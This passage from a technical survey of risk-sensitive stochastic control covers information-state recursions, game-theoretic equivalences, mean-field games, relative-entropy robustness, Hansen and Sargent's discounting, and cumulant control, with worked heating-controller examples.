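where ρ is the Gaussian density of the noise, with the appropriate dimension in each place. The first factor predicts the next state, the second compares the measurement with the state, and the third adds the running cost. If L = 0, this is the ordinary Bayesian filter before normalisation.

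Another recursion finds the control by working backwards. Let G_k(q) be the lowest expected exponential cost when the information state at step k is q. Then

G_M(q) = ∫q(x) exp(θΦ(x)/(2ε))dx,

G_k(q) = min over u of ∫G_{k+1}(q_{k+1})dy,

where q_{k+1} depends on u and on the next measurement y. James and colleagues wrote the average over y with a change of measure like that of Bensoussan and van Schuppen. The control that attains the minimum is optimal, and it depends on past measurements only through q. This result is exact at every noise level.

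A machine that is either working or broken shows what the function q does. The machine starts in working order, breaks down with probability 0.1 in each period and then stays broken. Running a broken machine costs 4 per period, but the operator does not see this cost. A sensor gives an alarm with probability 0.8 if the machine is broken and 0.2 if it works. Suppose θ = 0.5 and ε = 1, and the sensor is silent after the first period and gives an alarm after the second. The probability that the machine is broken is then 36 per cent, but the broken state's share of q is 44 per cent. The share is higher because a machine that broke down in the first period has already caused a hidden cost of 4, and the exponential multiplies the weight of that history by e.

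Fernandez-Gaucherand and Marcus, in *Risk-Sensitive Optimal Control of Hidden Markov Models*, studied such finite systems, where q is a list of numbers. They noted that the ordinary posterior probabilities are not sufficient for optimal control under the exponential criterion. Albert Shiryaev had shown in the 1960s that they can fail for costs that do not add up over time, but at least one later paper overlooked this and claimed that policies based on them were optimal. Multiplying q by a constant does not change the best action, so in the machine example the operator needs only the 44 per cent. If replacing the machine always resets it to the same state, the information states at which replacement is optimal form a convex set, which with two states is a single range of shares.

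### Two limits

James and colleagues then let the noise tend to zero with θ fixed. The information state behaves like exp(θp_k(x)/(2ε)), where p_k satisfies

p_{k+1}(z) = max over x of [p_k(x) + L(x, u_k) − |z − b(x, u_k)|²/θ − |y_{k+1} − h(x)|²/θ].

A maximum replaces the integral, and quadratic penalties replace the Gaussian densities. The function p_k is a nonlinear form of Whittle's past stress.

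The backward recursion becomes

G_k(p) = min over u of max over y of G_{k+1}(p_{k+1}),  G_M(p) = max over x of [p(x) + Φ(x)],

where G now denotes the limiting value. James and colleagues proved that this is the upper value of a deterministic game with incomplete information. The opponent chooses the initial state, the disturbances and the measurement errors, and the controller sees only the measurements. The limit uses large deviations in two places, for estimating the state and for choosing the control. The result also gave H-infinity control of nonlinear systems a definite structure, with an observer that runs forwards and a controller that one computes backwards.

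If θ instead tends to zero while the noise stays fixed, the exponential cost factor disappears from q, leaving the unnormalised conditional density of the state. After division by ∫q(x)dx, the risk-sensitive cost converges to the lowest expected cost. The same problem therefore leads to worst-case control or ordinary stochastic control, depending on which parameter tends to zero.

Baras and James (1997), in *Robust and Risk-Sensitive Output Feedback Control for Finite State Machines*, did the same for systems with finitely many states. They solved a game with deterministic uncertainty and a risk-sensitive problem with random uncertainty, using an information state for each, and connected the two problems by small-noise limits.

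### Why the recursion is hard to compute

The forward recursion is manageable when the state has one or two dimensions. With one state variable on a grid of 100 points, each update of p compares at most 100 × 100 pairs of old and new states.

The backward recursion is much harder because its argument is the function p. A computer must store a value of G_k for every possible p. If each of the 100 grid values of p can take only ten levels, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible functions. James and colleagues called this the essential difficulty of nonlinear robust control with incomplete measurements. They recommended looking for simpler controllers whose performance is close to the theoretical optimum.

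Finite systems have a related problem. Fernandez-Gaucherand and Marcus showed that G_k consists of linear pieces, as in the risk-neutral case. With two actions and two possible measurements, G_k can have up to 2 pieces with one step left, 8 with two, 128 with three, 32,768 with four, and more than 2 billion with five.

### When certainty equivalence works

Whittle's certainty equivalence would remove most of this computation. It applies the known-state feedback rule to the state that maximises p_k(x) + f_k(x), where f_k is the future stress. For the grid above, f_k has only 100 values. Başar and Bernhard proposed the same procedure for games with incomplete information.

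James and colleagues identified a condition under which it is optimal:

G_k(p) = max over x of [p(x) + f_k(x)]

for every step k and every information state p. The left-hand side is never smaller than the right-hand side, because a controller that must act without knowing the state cannot do better than one that learns the state before acting. Equality means that the game has a saddle point, so that neither the controller nor the opponent would change its choice after seeing the other's.

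The condition holds in the linear-quadratic problem below breakdown, where p is a downward parabola. It can fail when p has two peaks. Suppose a sensor in the heated room shows how far the temperature is from the target but not in which direction. The room is either 1 degree too warm, with p = 0, or 1 degree too cold, with p = −0.1. One hour remains, the final cost is u² + (x + u)², and no further disturbance occurs.

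For a known state, the best control is −x/2, and the cost is 0.5 in both cases. Under certainty equivalence, the controller assumes the warm state, because its total stress is 0.5 compared with 0.4 for the cold state, and orders −0.5 degrees. If the room is too cold, the cost less the penalty is then 2.4. The best order is −0.025 degrees, which limits the cost less the penalty to 0.95 in either state. The maximum of p + f is 0.5, well below 0.95, so the saddle-point condition fails.

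Bo Bernhardsson gave a counterexample to the general principle in 1992. When the condition holds, the policy is optimal for the deterministic game and approximately optimal for the risk-sensitive problem at low noise. But checking the condition for every p may require computing the function G, which the designer hoped to avoid.

### Games over an infinite horizon

For tasks without a fixed end, the criterion is the risk-sensitive cost per unit of time, c. In the equation for V, c replaces the time derivative:

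c = min over u of [b·∇V + L] + (ε/2)ΔV + (θ/4)|∇V|².

Runolfsson (1994), in *The equivalence between infinite-horizon optimal control … and stochastic differential games*, showed that infinite-horizon risk-sensitive control problems are equivalent to a stationary stochastic game for an auxiliary system. The method uses the theory of large deviations from the invariant measure, which estimates the probability that a system spends an unusual share of its time in some part of the state space. Runolfsson applied it to the LEQG problem with exact and with noisy measurements.

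The plant dx = u dt + dβ, with running cost x² + u² and θ = 0.25, illustrates the equivalence. The optimal control is −1.155x, and the opponent adds a drift of 0.289x. With this control and drift, the variance of the state settles at 0.577. The mean cost is then 1.347 per unit of time, and the opponent's penalty is 0.192. The difference, 1.155, equals the risk-sensitive cost from Jacobson's theory. The deterministic game could not produce this number, because the state would stay at zero without noise.

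Fleming and McEneaney obtained a similar characterisation in 1995 for nonlinear diffusions with exact measurements. They showed that the optimal growth rate is the value of a stochastic game with an average cost, and that the small-noise limit is again a deterministic game. In *Numerical methods for infinite horizon risk sensitive stochastic control* (1994), Fleming and Yang used the game's partial differential equation to compute solutions.

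Over an infinite horizon, the deterministic equation for nonlinear H-infinity control generally has infinitely many viscosity solutions, so a numerical method may find the wrong one, as Xiao and Başar (2003) note in *Optimal Control of Nonlinear Uncertain Systems over an Infinite Horizon*. Even the simple system dx/dt = u + w with running cost x² + u² has this problem. The correct solution is V = x²/√(1 − θ). For any a > 0, another solution follows the same curve up to x = a and then turns downwards as (2a² − x²)/√(1 − θ). It passes the viscosity test because its kink at a points upwards. This function eventually becomes negative, but the true value cannot, because the opponent can choose w = 0 and keep the cost nonnegative. Xiao and Başar approached the correct solution through finite-horizon problems, where a final condition selects it.

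### Diffusions that are stable only in part

In much of the later work on diffusions, researchers have tried to weaken the conditions under which a stationary policy is optimal. Biswas and Borkar describe the stochastic game as one of three main approaches. The theory long assumed either that the system was stable under every stationary control or that the cost was high far from the origin, which would penalize instability.

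Anugu and Pang (2025), in *Ergodic Risk Sensitive Control of Diffusions under a General Structural Hypothesis*, divide the state space into two regions and need only one condition in each. In the first, the running cost must grow without bound as the state moves away from the origin. In the second, the system's dynamics must bring the state back strongly enough under every control. They also require that the noise act in all directions, that its size not depend on the control, and that at least one stationary policy have a finite risk-sensitive cost.

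The last condition is necessary because stability alone does not keep an exponential cost finite. For the stable system dx = −x dt + dβ with running cost ax², the risk-sensitive cost is infinite whenever θa exceeds 1. For a similar reason, constants matter more than in the theory of average costs. Anugu and Pang use a test function to measure how far the system can move outwards in the region where the cost grows. The function's relative growth rate may not exceed a constant plus a fixed fraction, below 1, of the running cost. In the ordinary average-cost theory one can rescale the functions to satisfy such a condition, but with an exponential criterion, doubling the cost has the same effect on decisions as doubling θ.

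Their motivating example is a service network with three classes of customers and two pools of servers. One class can have a long queue while servers for another class are idle. The cost depends on the total number of customers, so it is low when that total is close to capacity, even if the imbalance is large. It is also not known whether every stationary policy keeps the network stable. For these reasons, neither classical assumption can be used, but the mixed one holds.

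Anugu and Pang first add a small extra cost that grows in every direction, so that the modified problem satisfies the classical high-cost assumption. They then represent its exponential cost as the most an opponent can achieve, with the same quadratic penalty as before. The hard step is showing that the opponent does not push the system off to infinity, where long-run averages would lose their meaning. In their approximating games, the opponent acts only within a bounded region. Finally, they let the extra cost tend to zero and show that the optimal values converge.

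They prove that the optimality equation has a unique positive solution, up to scale, and that a stationary policy is optimal if and only if it minimises the expression in that equation almost everywhere. They also prove that no policy can do better by using the past or additional randomness. This last result was new even for problems in which the cost grows in every direction. For ordinary average costs, the corresponding result is easy to prove because the cost is linear in the fraction of time the system spends in each state. The equivalent game has this property, although the exponential cost does not.

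The optimal cost converges to the lowest ordinary average cost as θ tends to zero if there is also a stationary policy that is nearly optimal for the average cost and has a finite risk-sensitive cost for some positive θ.

### Many risk-averse players

In all these games the opponent represents noise. Real systems may also have several controllers, each with its own cost. *Nash equilibria of risk-sensitive nonlinear stochastic differential games* studies such problems when the controllers interact weakly. At certain parameter values the game separates into independent risk-sensitive control problems, each equivalent to a zero-sum game against a disturbance. The paper examines how the equilibrium changes near those values.

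Mean-field games simplify the analysis of large populations. A single agent has little influence on the population's average, so each can treat that average as given. In equilibrium, the agents' best responses must reproduce the average they assumed. In *Risk-sensitive mean field stochastic games*, Tembine derived a pair of equations for the risk-sensitive case. One runs backwards in time and gives the best response, and the other runs forwards and describes the population.

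As an example, let every agent follow dx = u dt + dβ with the cost rate (x − z/2)² + u², where z is the population average. Each agent wants to be close to half of this average. Suppose that over a long horizon z decays towards zero at a rate r. Each agent's best response then implies a rate for the whole population, and the two agree if

r² − (1/√(1 − θ) − √(1 − θ))r − ½ = 0.

The positive solution is 0.71 for θ = 0 and 0.87 for θ = 0.25. Unconnected agents would return to zero at rates of 1 and 1.15, respectively. The wish to stay near the others slows the agents' return, and risk aversion partly offsets this slowing.

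In *Risk-Sensitive Linear-Quadratic-Gaussian Graphon Mean-Field Games*, Chen and Huang (2026) let some neighbours affect an agent more than others do. The agents form a large network in which each pair has a connection strength between 0 and 1. As the network grows, its pattern of connections approaches a graphon, a function g(α, β) that gives the strength between positions α and β. An agent at position α then responds to its own weighted average z_α.

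For a given z_α, the agent solves an LEQG problem with the control

u = −R⁻¹B'(Πx + S_α).

The matrix Π comes from Jacobson's Riccati equation and is the same for all agents. The vector S_α depends on the agent's position and on the future path of z_α. To guarantee a solution, Chen and Huang assume that BR⁻¹B' − θW has no negative eigenvalues at any time, which means the control must be at least as strong as the opponent in every direction. A short task doesn't require this condition, since the Riccati equation may have a solution over a limited horizon even if the opponent is stronger.

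The equations for all positions depend on one another through the averages. Chen and Huang prove that the equations have a unique solution when the interaction is weak enough for repeated substitution to converge, or when the equations satisfy a monotonicity condition.

Chen and Huang also prove that when each agent in a finite population follows the resulting strategy, using only its own state and quantities computed in advance, the most that any agent could gain by changing its strategy tends to zero as the population grows. In risk-neutral games, it is usually enough to show that the mean-square error of the predicted average tends to zero, but this is not enough with an exponential cost. For example, if the error among N agents is N with probability 1/N³ and zero otherwise, its mean square is 1/N, which tends to zero, but its expected exponential is larger than exp(N)/N³, which grows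 without limit. Chen and Huang therefore estimate exponentials of the errors directly.

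## From 1995: risk aversion as protection against a wrong model

In the games described so far, the opponent chooses a disturbance and is penalized for its energy. In the 1990s, control theorists and economists generalized this by letting the opponent choose the probability distribution of everything the controller doesn't control. The exponential cost then becomes the worst expected cost over all alternative models, after subtracting a penalty for how far each one departs from the designer's model. A risk-averse controller therefore also protects against errors in the model.

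### The variational formula

Let P be the nominal model, the distribution that the designer assumes, and let Q be an alternative. The relative entropy of Q from P is

D(Q‖P) = E_Q log(dQ/dP),

the average under Q of the log-likelihood ratio between the two models. It is zero if the models agree, and it is infinite if Q allows events that are impossible under P. For positive θ, if J is finite,

J = max over Q of [E_Q C − (2/θ) D(Q‖P)].

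To prove this, let Z = E_P exp(θC/2), and let Q* be the distribution that multiplies the probability of each outcome by exp(θC/2)/Z. This reweighting is called exponential tilting. For any Q with finite relative entropy,

log(dQ/dP) = log(dQ/dQ*) + θC/2 − log Z.

Averaging under Q, multiplying by 2/θ and rearranging gives

E_Q C − (2/θ) D(Q‖P) = J − (2/θ) D(Q‖Q*).

Relative entropy is never negative, because s log s ≥ s − 1 for every positive s, and it is zero only if the two distributions are the same. The right-hand side is therefore at most J, and it equals J when Q = Q*. For negative θ, the same argument gives a minimum.

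The heating controller costs 5 on nine days out of ten and 55 on the tenth. At θ = 0.02, tilting raises the probability of an expensive day from 10 to 15.5 per cent and the mean cost from 10 to 12.741. Subtracting the charge for tilting, 1.456, gives 11.285, the value of J found at the start.

For a Gaussian cost with mean m and variance v, tilting moves the mean to m + θv/2 and leaves the variance unchanged. Shifting a Gaussian mean by d has relative entropy d²/(2v), so the penalty is θv/4 and J = m + (θ/4)v, as before. For C = x² with x standard normal, tilting raises the variance of x to 1/(1 − θ). At θ = 0.5 the variance, and so the expected cost, is 2, the penalty is 0.61 and J is 1.39. When θ ≥ 1, breakdown occurs again because the opponent can keep raising the variance, and each increase adds more to the expected cost than to the penalty.

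In *Connections between stochastic control and dynamic games* (1996), Dai Pra, Meneghini and Runggaldier used this duality to derive the game that corresponds to a given risk-sensitive problem. Their method is essentially the same in discrete and continuous time, with full or partial measurements. It also works in reverse, so one can solve a stochastic game by solving a risk-sensitive control problem.

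The relative-entropy penalty reduces to Jacobson's when the opponent only adds w to the mean of Gaussian noise with covariance W. The relative entropy is then w'W⁻¹w/2, and the penalty is (1/θ)w'W⁻¹w. In discrete time the opponent can also change the variance. For the heating problem at θ = 0.25, the worst model adds a drift of 0.19 times the temperature error and raises the noise variance from 1 to 1.78. The mean cost under this model is 3.453 per hour, and subtracting the penalty of 1.136 gives the risk-sensitive cost of 2.32. Jacobson's deterministic game, started at 20 degrees, had a value of zero because its opponent could not make the weather more variable.

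The worst model in this example is still linear and Gaussian. Yoon, Ugrinovskii and Petersen show more generally that the worst system is the nominal one with altered parameters (*On the worst-case disturbance of minimax optimal control*).

### A guarantee for every model

Since J is a maximum over Q, every model satisfies

E_Q C ≤ J + (2/θ) D(Q‖P).

The designer calculates J from the nominal model alone, and the bound holds for any true model, including nonlinear and non-Gaussian ones. The gap between the two sides equals (2/θ) D(Q‖Q*) by the identity in the proof, so the bound is exact for the worst model, Q*, and loosens as Q moves away from it.

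Suppose that the heating controller uses the optimal gain for θ = 0.25, and the weather is more variable than the designer assumed:

| True noise variance | Relative entropy per hour | Bound on mean cost per hour | Actual mean cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2.32 | 1.67 |
| 1.5 | 0.047 | 2.69 | 2.51 |
| 2 | 0.153 | 3.54 | 3.35 |
| 4 | 0.807 | 8.77 | 6.69 |

The bound is within 0.2 of the actual cost at variances of 1.5 and 2, which are close to the worst model's variance. It is looser when the nominal model is correct, and much looser when the variance is 4.

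A larger θ raises J but reduces how much each unit of relative entropy adds to the bound on mean cost. At θ = 0.1, the best controller has a mean cost of at most 1.82 + 20D per hour, where D is the relative entropy per hour. At θ = 0.4, the bound is 3.50 + 5D. The first bound is lower only when D is below about 0.11.

### Minimax LQG control

If the designer can state a bound d on the relative entropy, the guarantee also determines θ. For any fixed controller, the highest expected cost over all models with D(Q‖P) ≤ d is

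min over θ of [J(θ) + 2d/θ].

By the guarantee, the worst cost cannot exceed this number. Lagrange multiplier theory shows that it equals this number, because expected cost is linear and relative entropy is convex in Q. *Minimax LQG Control* (Petersen, 2006) works an example that corresponds to C = x² and d = ½. The minimum is at θ = 0.68, and the worst mean cost is 3.15. If the opponent could shift only the mean of x, it could raise the mean cost to no more than 2.

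The designer minimises over both the controller and θ, and can do so in either order. For each θ, the designer solves an ordinary LEQG problem and adds 2d/θ to its optimal cost. The θ with the lowest total gives the controller with the smallest worst-case expected cost. Petersen, Matthew James and Paul Dupuis introduced this approach for discrete time in 2000 and proved that it gives the exact minimax value, even when the controller has only noisy measurements. Valery Ugrinovskii and Petersen had published a continuous-time version in 1999.

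For the heating problem, with exact measurements and a long horizon, the search gives:

| Bound d per hour | θ | Gain | Mean cost if the model is correct | Worst mean cost | Worst mean cost, LQG gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.618 | 1.62 | 1.62 | 1.62 |
| 0.01 | 0.093 | 0.663 | 1.62 | 2.02 | 2.03 |
| 0.1 | 0.225 | 0.741 | 1.66 | 3.10 | 3.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.345 | 0.833 | 1.74 | 5.80 | 6.61 |

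A bound of 0.1 allows a steady draught of 0.45 degrees an hour, or noise with a standard deviation of 1.33 instead of 1. The protection helps little in this problem unless the model may be badly wrong. At d = 0.5, the minimax gain lowers the worst-case mean cost by 12 per cent and raises the nominal mean cost by 8 per cent.

A fixed d suits errors in the noise distribution. Errors in the dynamics usually grow with the state and the control, so Petersen uses the condition

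D(Q‖P) ≤ E_Q[½Σ|z_t|²] + d,

where z_t is a linear function of the state and control. If the neglected dynamics return a disturbance no larger than z_t, they satisfy this condition. It therefore covers the norm-bounded errors of H-infinity theory as well as changes in the noise. The problem is still LEQG, but the cost gains a term |z_t|²/θ at each step.

Petersen tested this on an unstable plant with two state variables, whose deviations grow by about 10 per cent a step without control. The actuator could deliver anything from half to one and a half times the commanded effort. The ordinary LQG controller did slightly better than the minimax one when the actuator delivered exactly the commanded effort, but the minimax controller did much better over the whole range of errors.

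To compare values of θ, the designer needs the full optimal cost, including the constants that do not affect the gain. Shaiju and Petersen derived their formula for this purpose, and it allows correlated process and sensor noise. *Minimax LQG control of stochastic partially observed uncertain systems* constructs the infinite-horizon controller from a pair of algebraic Riccati equations.

The main restriction is that relative entropy can be infinite for ordinary errors. If the model contains an exact equation, such as velocity being the rate of change of position, any error in that equation, however small, has infinite relative entropy, and the guarantee gives no protection against it. A designer who distrusts such an equation must add some noise to it.

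### Hansen and Sargent's discounting

Economists had a practical reason to modify the LEQG criterion. They usually discount future costs by a factor β in models with no final date, and they want a decision rule that stays the same over time. Discounting each cost inside the exponential makes the optimal rule change over time, as Jaquette had found for Markov decision processes. Hopkins (1994), in *Exponential linear quadratic optimal control with discounting*, derived the solution for linear systems, where the optimal control also varies with time.

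*Discounted Linear Exponential Quadratic Gaussian Control*, which Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent published in 1995 and reprinted in 2014, avoids this with the nested form of discounting, in which the discount factor stands outside the logarithm:

J_t = c_t + β(2/θ) log E_t exp(θJ_{t+1}/2).

Here c_t is the present cost and E_t is the expectation given what the decision maker knows at time t. The Riccati equation differs from Jacobson's only by a factor β in front of Π̃.

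In the variational formula, the two approaches differ in how they penalize the opponent for distorting the model. With discounting inside the exponential, a distortion ten years from now carries the same penalty as one today, but the damage it does is discounted, so the opponent gradually stops distorting the model. Hansen and Sargent's recursion discounts the penalty as well, so a distortion that is worthwhile this year is also worthwhile next year.

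Vitale moved the discount factor again, placing it inside the exponential but keeping θ constant:

J_t = c_t + (2/θ) log E_t exp(θβJ_{t+1}/2).

When the controller knows the state, Vitale's criterion equals Hansen and Sargent's with θβ in place of θ. The position of β matters when measurements are noisy. In Vitale's version, exp(θJ_t/2) is the expectation of exp(θ(c_t + βJ_{t+1})/2). This is a single average, so Whittle's method of maximising the stress applies. In Hansen and Sargent's version, the expectation is raised to the power β and cannot be merged with the average over hidden states. Vitale concluded that their criterion could not accommodate noisy measurements.

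For the heating problem with β = 0.9, θ = 0.25 and exact measurements, the three versions give these gains:

| Version | First hour | After 5 hours | After 10 hours | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted total cost inside the exponential | 0.712 | 0.655 | 0.626 | 0.588 |
| Hansen and Sargent | 0.734 | 0.734 | 0.734 | 0.734 |
| Vitale | 0.715 | 0.715 | 0.715 | 0.715 |

The limit in the first row is the discounted LQG gain.

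Both recursive forms had precedents in work on finite-state systems. Coraluppi and Marcus (1998), in *Risk-Sensitive, Minimax, and Mixed Risk-Neutral/Minimax Control of Markov Decision Processes*, compare Hansen and Sargent's criterion to a formulation that Evan Porteus studied in 1975. They credit Eagle with another 1975 formulation, which has the same form as Vitale's. They also point out a drawback of making the policy stationary, which is that the resulting policy does not, in general, optimise the expected value of any utility function of the total cost.

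### Decision makers who doubt their model

In *Acknowledging Misspecification in Macroeconomic Theory* (2001), Hansen and Sargent used the criterion to describe people who know that their model is only an approximation. In rational-expectations models, which are standard in macroeconomics, households and firms know the true probabilities. Economists are less confident. They remove seasonal movements that their models fit badly from the data, or they require a model to match only selected facts. Hansen and Sargent wanted the people inside the model to have the same doubts.

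They represent a doubt as a change in the mean of the shocks, which may depend on the past in any way, including nonlinearly. This lets errors in the dynamics enter the model as if they were disturbances. With relative entropy as the charge, the decision maker again faces Jacobson's game. (Their risk parameter σ is −θ, and the symbol θ in their papers stands for the penalty 1/θ.)

One of their examples is a central bank that sets interest rates to keep inflation and output stable, in a small model by Laurence Ball. They compared the policies for θ = 0, 0.04 and 0.085 under increasingly harmful distortions of the model. The risk-neutral policy was best when Ball's model was correct, but its performance fell fastest as the distortions grew, and the other two policies eventually overtook it. The distortions come from the same theory that produced the policies, so the comparison demonstrates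 the guarantee but doesn't show that real economies depart from Ball's model in these directions.

### Caution or patience?

In 2004 Hansen and Sargent applied the theory to saving. A household receives an uncertain income and wants to keep its consumption close to a fixed target, which it cannot yet afford. With θ = 0 and an interest rate that offsets its impatience, the household expects to consume as much next period as it does today. If it distrusts its income model, it forecasts with the worst-case model, which predicts lower income, so it saves more now. In the numerical example, it expects to close 0.24 per cent of the gap to the target each period.

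An economist who sees only income and saving cannot identify this caution. A household with θ = 0 and a discount factor of 0.9995 instead of 0.9971 would save exactly the same amounts, but out of patience rather than fear of bad income. QuantEcon's *LQ Consumption Smoothing*, an online lecture, extends this to a whole economy. The consumers in that economy have different values of θ and β and different worst-case models, yet they all follow the same saving rule, and the interest rate is the same as it would be without distrust.

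Asset prices can separate the two explanations. A cautious household pays less for an investment that does badly when the household's income is low, while patience affects the price differently. QuantEcon's *Robust Permanent Income and Pricing* presents the 1999 study in which Hansen, Sargent and Thomas Tallarini used this difference. Data on saving narrow the possible combinations of θ and β, and the market price of risk, which is the extra return that investors require per unit of risk, then helps to determine θ.

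### Risk aversion or distrust?

Asset prices show that θ is positive but not why. Two heating engineers might both use θ = 0.25 for different reasons. One trusts the weather model and dislikes variable bills. The other cares only about the average bill but suspects that the model is wrong. By the variational formula they have the same objective, so they choose the same gain of 0.758. They would also agree on the price of any insurance whose payment depends on the same weather. No amount of data from this one problem can distinguish their motives.

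Howard and Matheson's derivation supports the risk-averse reading, because it obtains the exponential from a preference about gambles with known odds and requires neither a wrong model nor an opponent. Economists can also treat the recursive version as a case of the preferences that Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin proposed in 1989. These separate a person's dislike of risk from the willingness to move consumption between periods, which ordinary discounted expected utility ties together. Coraluppi and Marcus's result weakens the case for the risk-averse reading somewhat, because a recursion with discounting can't be defended as expected utility of the total cost.

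Hansen and Sargent defend the other reading, that θ reflects doubt about the model, with Daniel Ellsberg's experiments, published in 1961. Many people prefer to bet on an urn whose mix of colours they know over one whose mix is unknown, whichever colour wins. No single probability for the unknown urn explains this preference for both colours, but people who consider a set of models and guard against the worst one behave this way. On this view θ should also depend on the situation, unlike a fixed attitude to known risks, since the same person may trust the odds of a roulette wheel and doubt a thirty-year income forecast.

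One objection to the distrust reading is that the worst-case model depends on what the decision maker stands to lose. With C = x² and θ = 0.25, the worst-case variance of x is 1.33. If the cost of every error doubles, the variance rises to 2. A person's opinion about the weather should not change because heating has become more expensive. Hansen and Sargent show that a robust rule is optimal for someone who believes the worst-case model, which gives the rule a Bayesian justification. But they describe the distorted forecast as a deliberate way of finding a rule that works acceptably under many models, so the decision maker need not believe it.

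Reading θ as distrust of the model also gives a way to judge whether its value is reasonable. In *Robust Permanent Income and Pricing with Filtering*, Hansen, Sargent and Wang (2002) limit θ with detection error probabilities, the chance that a statistical test on the available data picks the wrong one of two models. They also let part of the state be hidden, a case that Vitale found missing from the earlier criterion. In the heating problem, a steady draught of 0.45 degrees an hour has a relative entropy of 0.1 per hour. After a day of hourly data, a likelihood test with equal prior odds between this draught and no draught would pick the wrong model 14 per cent of the time. After 100 hours, the error rate is 1.3 per cent. An engineer with a week of records therefore has little reason to guard against an undetected draught of this size. Someone who reads θ as a taste has no comparable test,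 because weather data do not show how much a person ought to dislike variable bills.

Whittle (1994), in *Risk-Sensitivity, Large Deviations and Stochastic-Control*, gave reasons to regard the exponential as a natural criterion. Whittle (2002), in *Risk Sensitivity, A Strangely Pervasive Concept*, published in the same journal issue as the paper by Hansen, Sargent and Wang, remarked that this simple concept reveals associations between seemingly unrelated issues and forces people to clarify them. The dispute over θ is a good example, since the mathematics was settled well before economists agreed on what the parameter measures.

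An experiment can separate the two readings only if it includes choices with both known and unknown odds. Strzalecki (2011), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences*, gave axioms for Hansen and Sargent's criterion and showed how to measure its parameter from observable choices. Suppose a person faces two coin tosses, each of which costs 0 or 10, and only the first coin is known to be fair. If they would pay 5 to avoid the first toss and 6.20 to avoid the second, they are neutral towards known risks, and θ = 0.2 measures their distrust. If they would pay 6.20 in both cases, the same θ measures ordinary risk aversion. Intermediate answers are also possible, and a person can have both attitudes at once.

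Hansen and Miao (2018), in *Aversion to Ambiguity and Model Misspecification in Dynamic Stochastic Environments*, divide distrust of models into two parts. Ambiguity is doubt about how much weight each of several models deserves, and misspecification is the possibility that all of them are wrong. A heating engineer might be unsure whether the coming winter will follow the mild or the severe model, and also suspect that neither describes the wind correctly. More records may settle the first doubt but leave the second. A single θ cannot express different degrees of concern about the two.

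## Controlling variance directly, from the 1960s to the 2020s

Engineers often describe the exponential criterion as a penalty on variance, which the expansion of J supports only when θ is small. According to *Equivalence Between Continuous-Time Risk-Sensitive Control and Rényi Divergence Minimization* (2026), for example, a positive θ penalises the variance of the cost, and the criterion sets up an explicit trade-off between mean and variance. Cherian and colleagues more carefully say that the criterion penalises costs above the average more than costs below it. A designer who wants low variance can also minimise it directly, and control engineers had started to do so before Howard and Matheson's article appeared.

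### One chance to perform

In *On Minimal-Variance Control of Linear Systems with Quadratic Loss*, Michael Sain (1965) argued that the expected cost is a good criterion when a system repeats the same task many times, as in target practice. But if only one attempt is possible and the standard deviation is large, the actual cost could be far above even a good average. Sain therefore fixed the expected cost at a chosen level and looked for the control with the smallest variance.

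These controls were open-loop, which means that the controller fixes them in advance. The state is then a planned path m plus the accumulated noise e, and its square is m² + 2me + e². The planner can change only m. Take two hours of the heating problem with σ = 1 and a room that starts 2 degrees too warm. If the planned deviations after one and two hours are m₁ and m₂, the variance of the total cost is

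14 + 4(m₁ + m₂)² + 4m₂².

The plan with the lowest mean cost uses controls of −1.2 and then −0.4 degrees, giving a mean of 9.4 and a variance of 20.4. A plan that removes the whole 2 degrees at once has a mean of 11 and a variance of 14, the lowest variance possible for a plan made in advance. In Sain's own one-variable example, the variance also changed little as the permitted mean rose, because most of it came from the noise. Without any limit on the mean, the optimal control became an impulse, because the cost of a control fixed in advance adds to the mean but not to the variance.

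With feedback from a temperature measurement after the first hour, the ordinary LQG rule has a mean of 8.9 and a variance of 13.9, both lower than the cautious plan's. Sain's *Control of linear systems according to the minimal variance criterion* (1966) published the approach in a journal, still for open-loop control. The minimal variance criterion is easily confused with minimum variance control, which minimises the variance of a system's output. *Mean and variance of the LQG cost function* (2016) explains the difference and derives formulas for the mean and variance of the cost.

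### Higher cumulants

In the 1970s Stanley Liberty, who worked with Sain, observed that if the system is linear and the noise is Gaussian, every cumulant of a quadratic cost is a quadratic function of the expected initial state. A designer can therefore work with a weighted sum of cumulants and choose the weights.

Sain, Won and Spencer (1995), in *Cumulants in risk-sensitive control*, laid the foundations for minimising the variance with full state feedback. They related their method to the exponential one by noting that risk-sensitive control manages an infinite linear combination of all the cumulants. In J, the nth cumulant has the weight (θ/2)ⁿ⁻¹/n!, so θ alone fixes every weight. LQG control keeps only the first cumulant, and minimal-variance control keeps only the first two.

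The freedom to choose weights makes the equations harder. In *Discounted Cost Infinite Time Horizon Cumulant Control*, Diersing, Won and Sain obtain coupled Riccati equations for the mean and variance of a discounted cost, whereas Jacobson needed only one equation. In *Statistical Control for Performance Shaping Using Cost Cumulants*, Kang, Aduba and Won (2014) also include skewness and kurtosis in order to shape the whole distribution of the cost. Won's *Cost-Cumulants and Risk-Sensitive Control* applies cumulant control to protecting buildings against earthquakes and risk-sensitive control to turning a satellite. *Variance Reduction of Quadcopter Trajectory Tracking in Turbulent Wind* (2021) uses Sain's criterion to control a small drone.

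### Does a larger θ lower the variance?

In the heating problem one can check this exactly. For a constant gain L, let a = 1 − L be the fraction of an error that remains after an hour. Over a long run with unit noise, the mean cost per hour is (1 + L²)/(1 − a²), and the variance of the total cost grows each hour by

2(1 + L²)²(1 + a²)/(1 − a²)³.

The third and fourth cumulants have similar formulas.

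| θ | LEQG gain | Mean per hour | Variance per hour | Third cumulant per hour | Fourth cumulant per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.618 | 1.62 | 7.02 | 74.6 | 1,324 |
| 0.1 | 0.667 | 1.63 | 6.60 | 63.3 | 1,007 |
| 0.25 | 0.758 | 1.67 | 6.29 | 52.2 | 701 |
| 0.4 | 0.884 | 1.81 | 6.70 | 51.0 | 597 |
| 0.5 (limit) | 1 | 2 | 8 | 64 | 768 |

The usual description is right up to about θ = 0.25, where the variance is about 10 per cent lower than with the LQG gain. The variance reaches its minimum of 6.29 at θ = 0.26, which corresponds to a gain of 0.766. From there to the breakdown point, more risk aversion raises both the mean and the variance, and at the limit the variance is higher than with no risk aversion.

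The controller still minimises J, but the variance term's share of the difference between J and the mean falls from 61 per cent at θ = 0.25 to 40 per cent at θ = 0.4. Higher cumulants make up the rest. Between these two values of θ, the controller increases the variance to reduce the third and fourth cumulants. Closer to breakdown, cumulants of ever higher order determine the gain.

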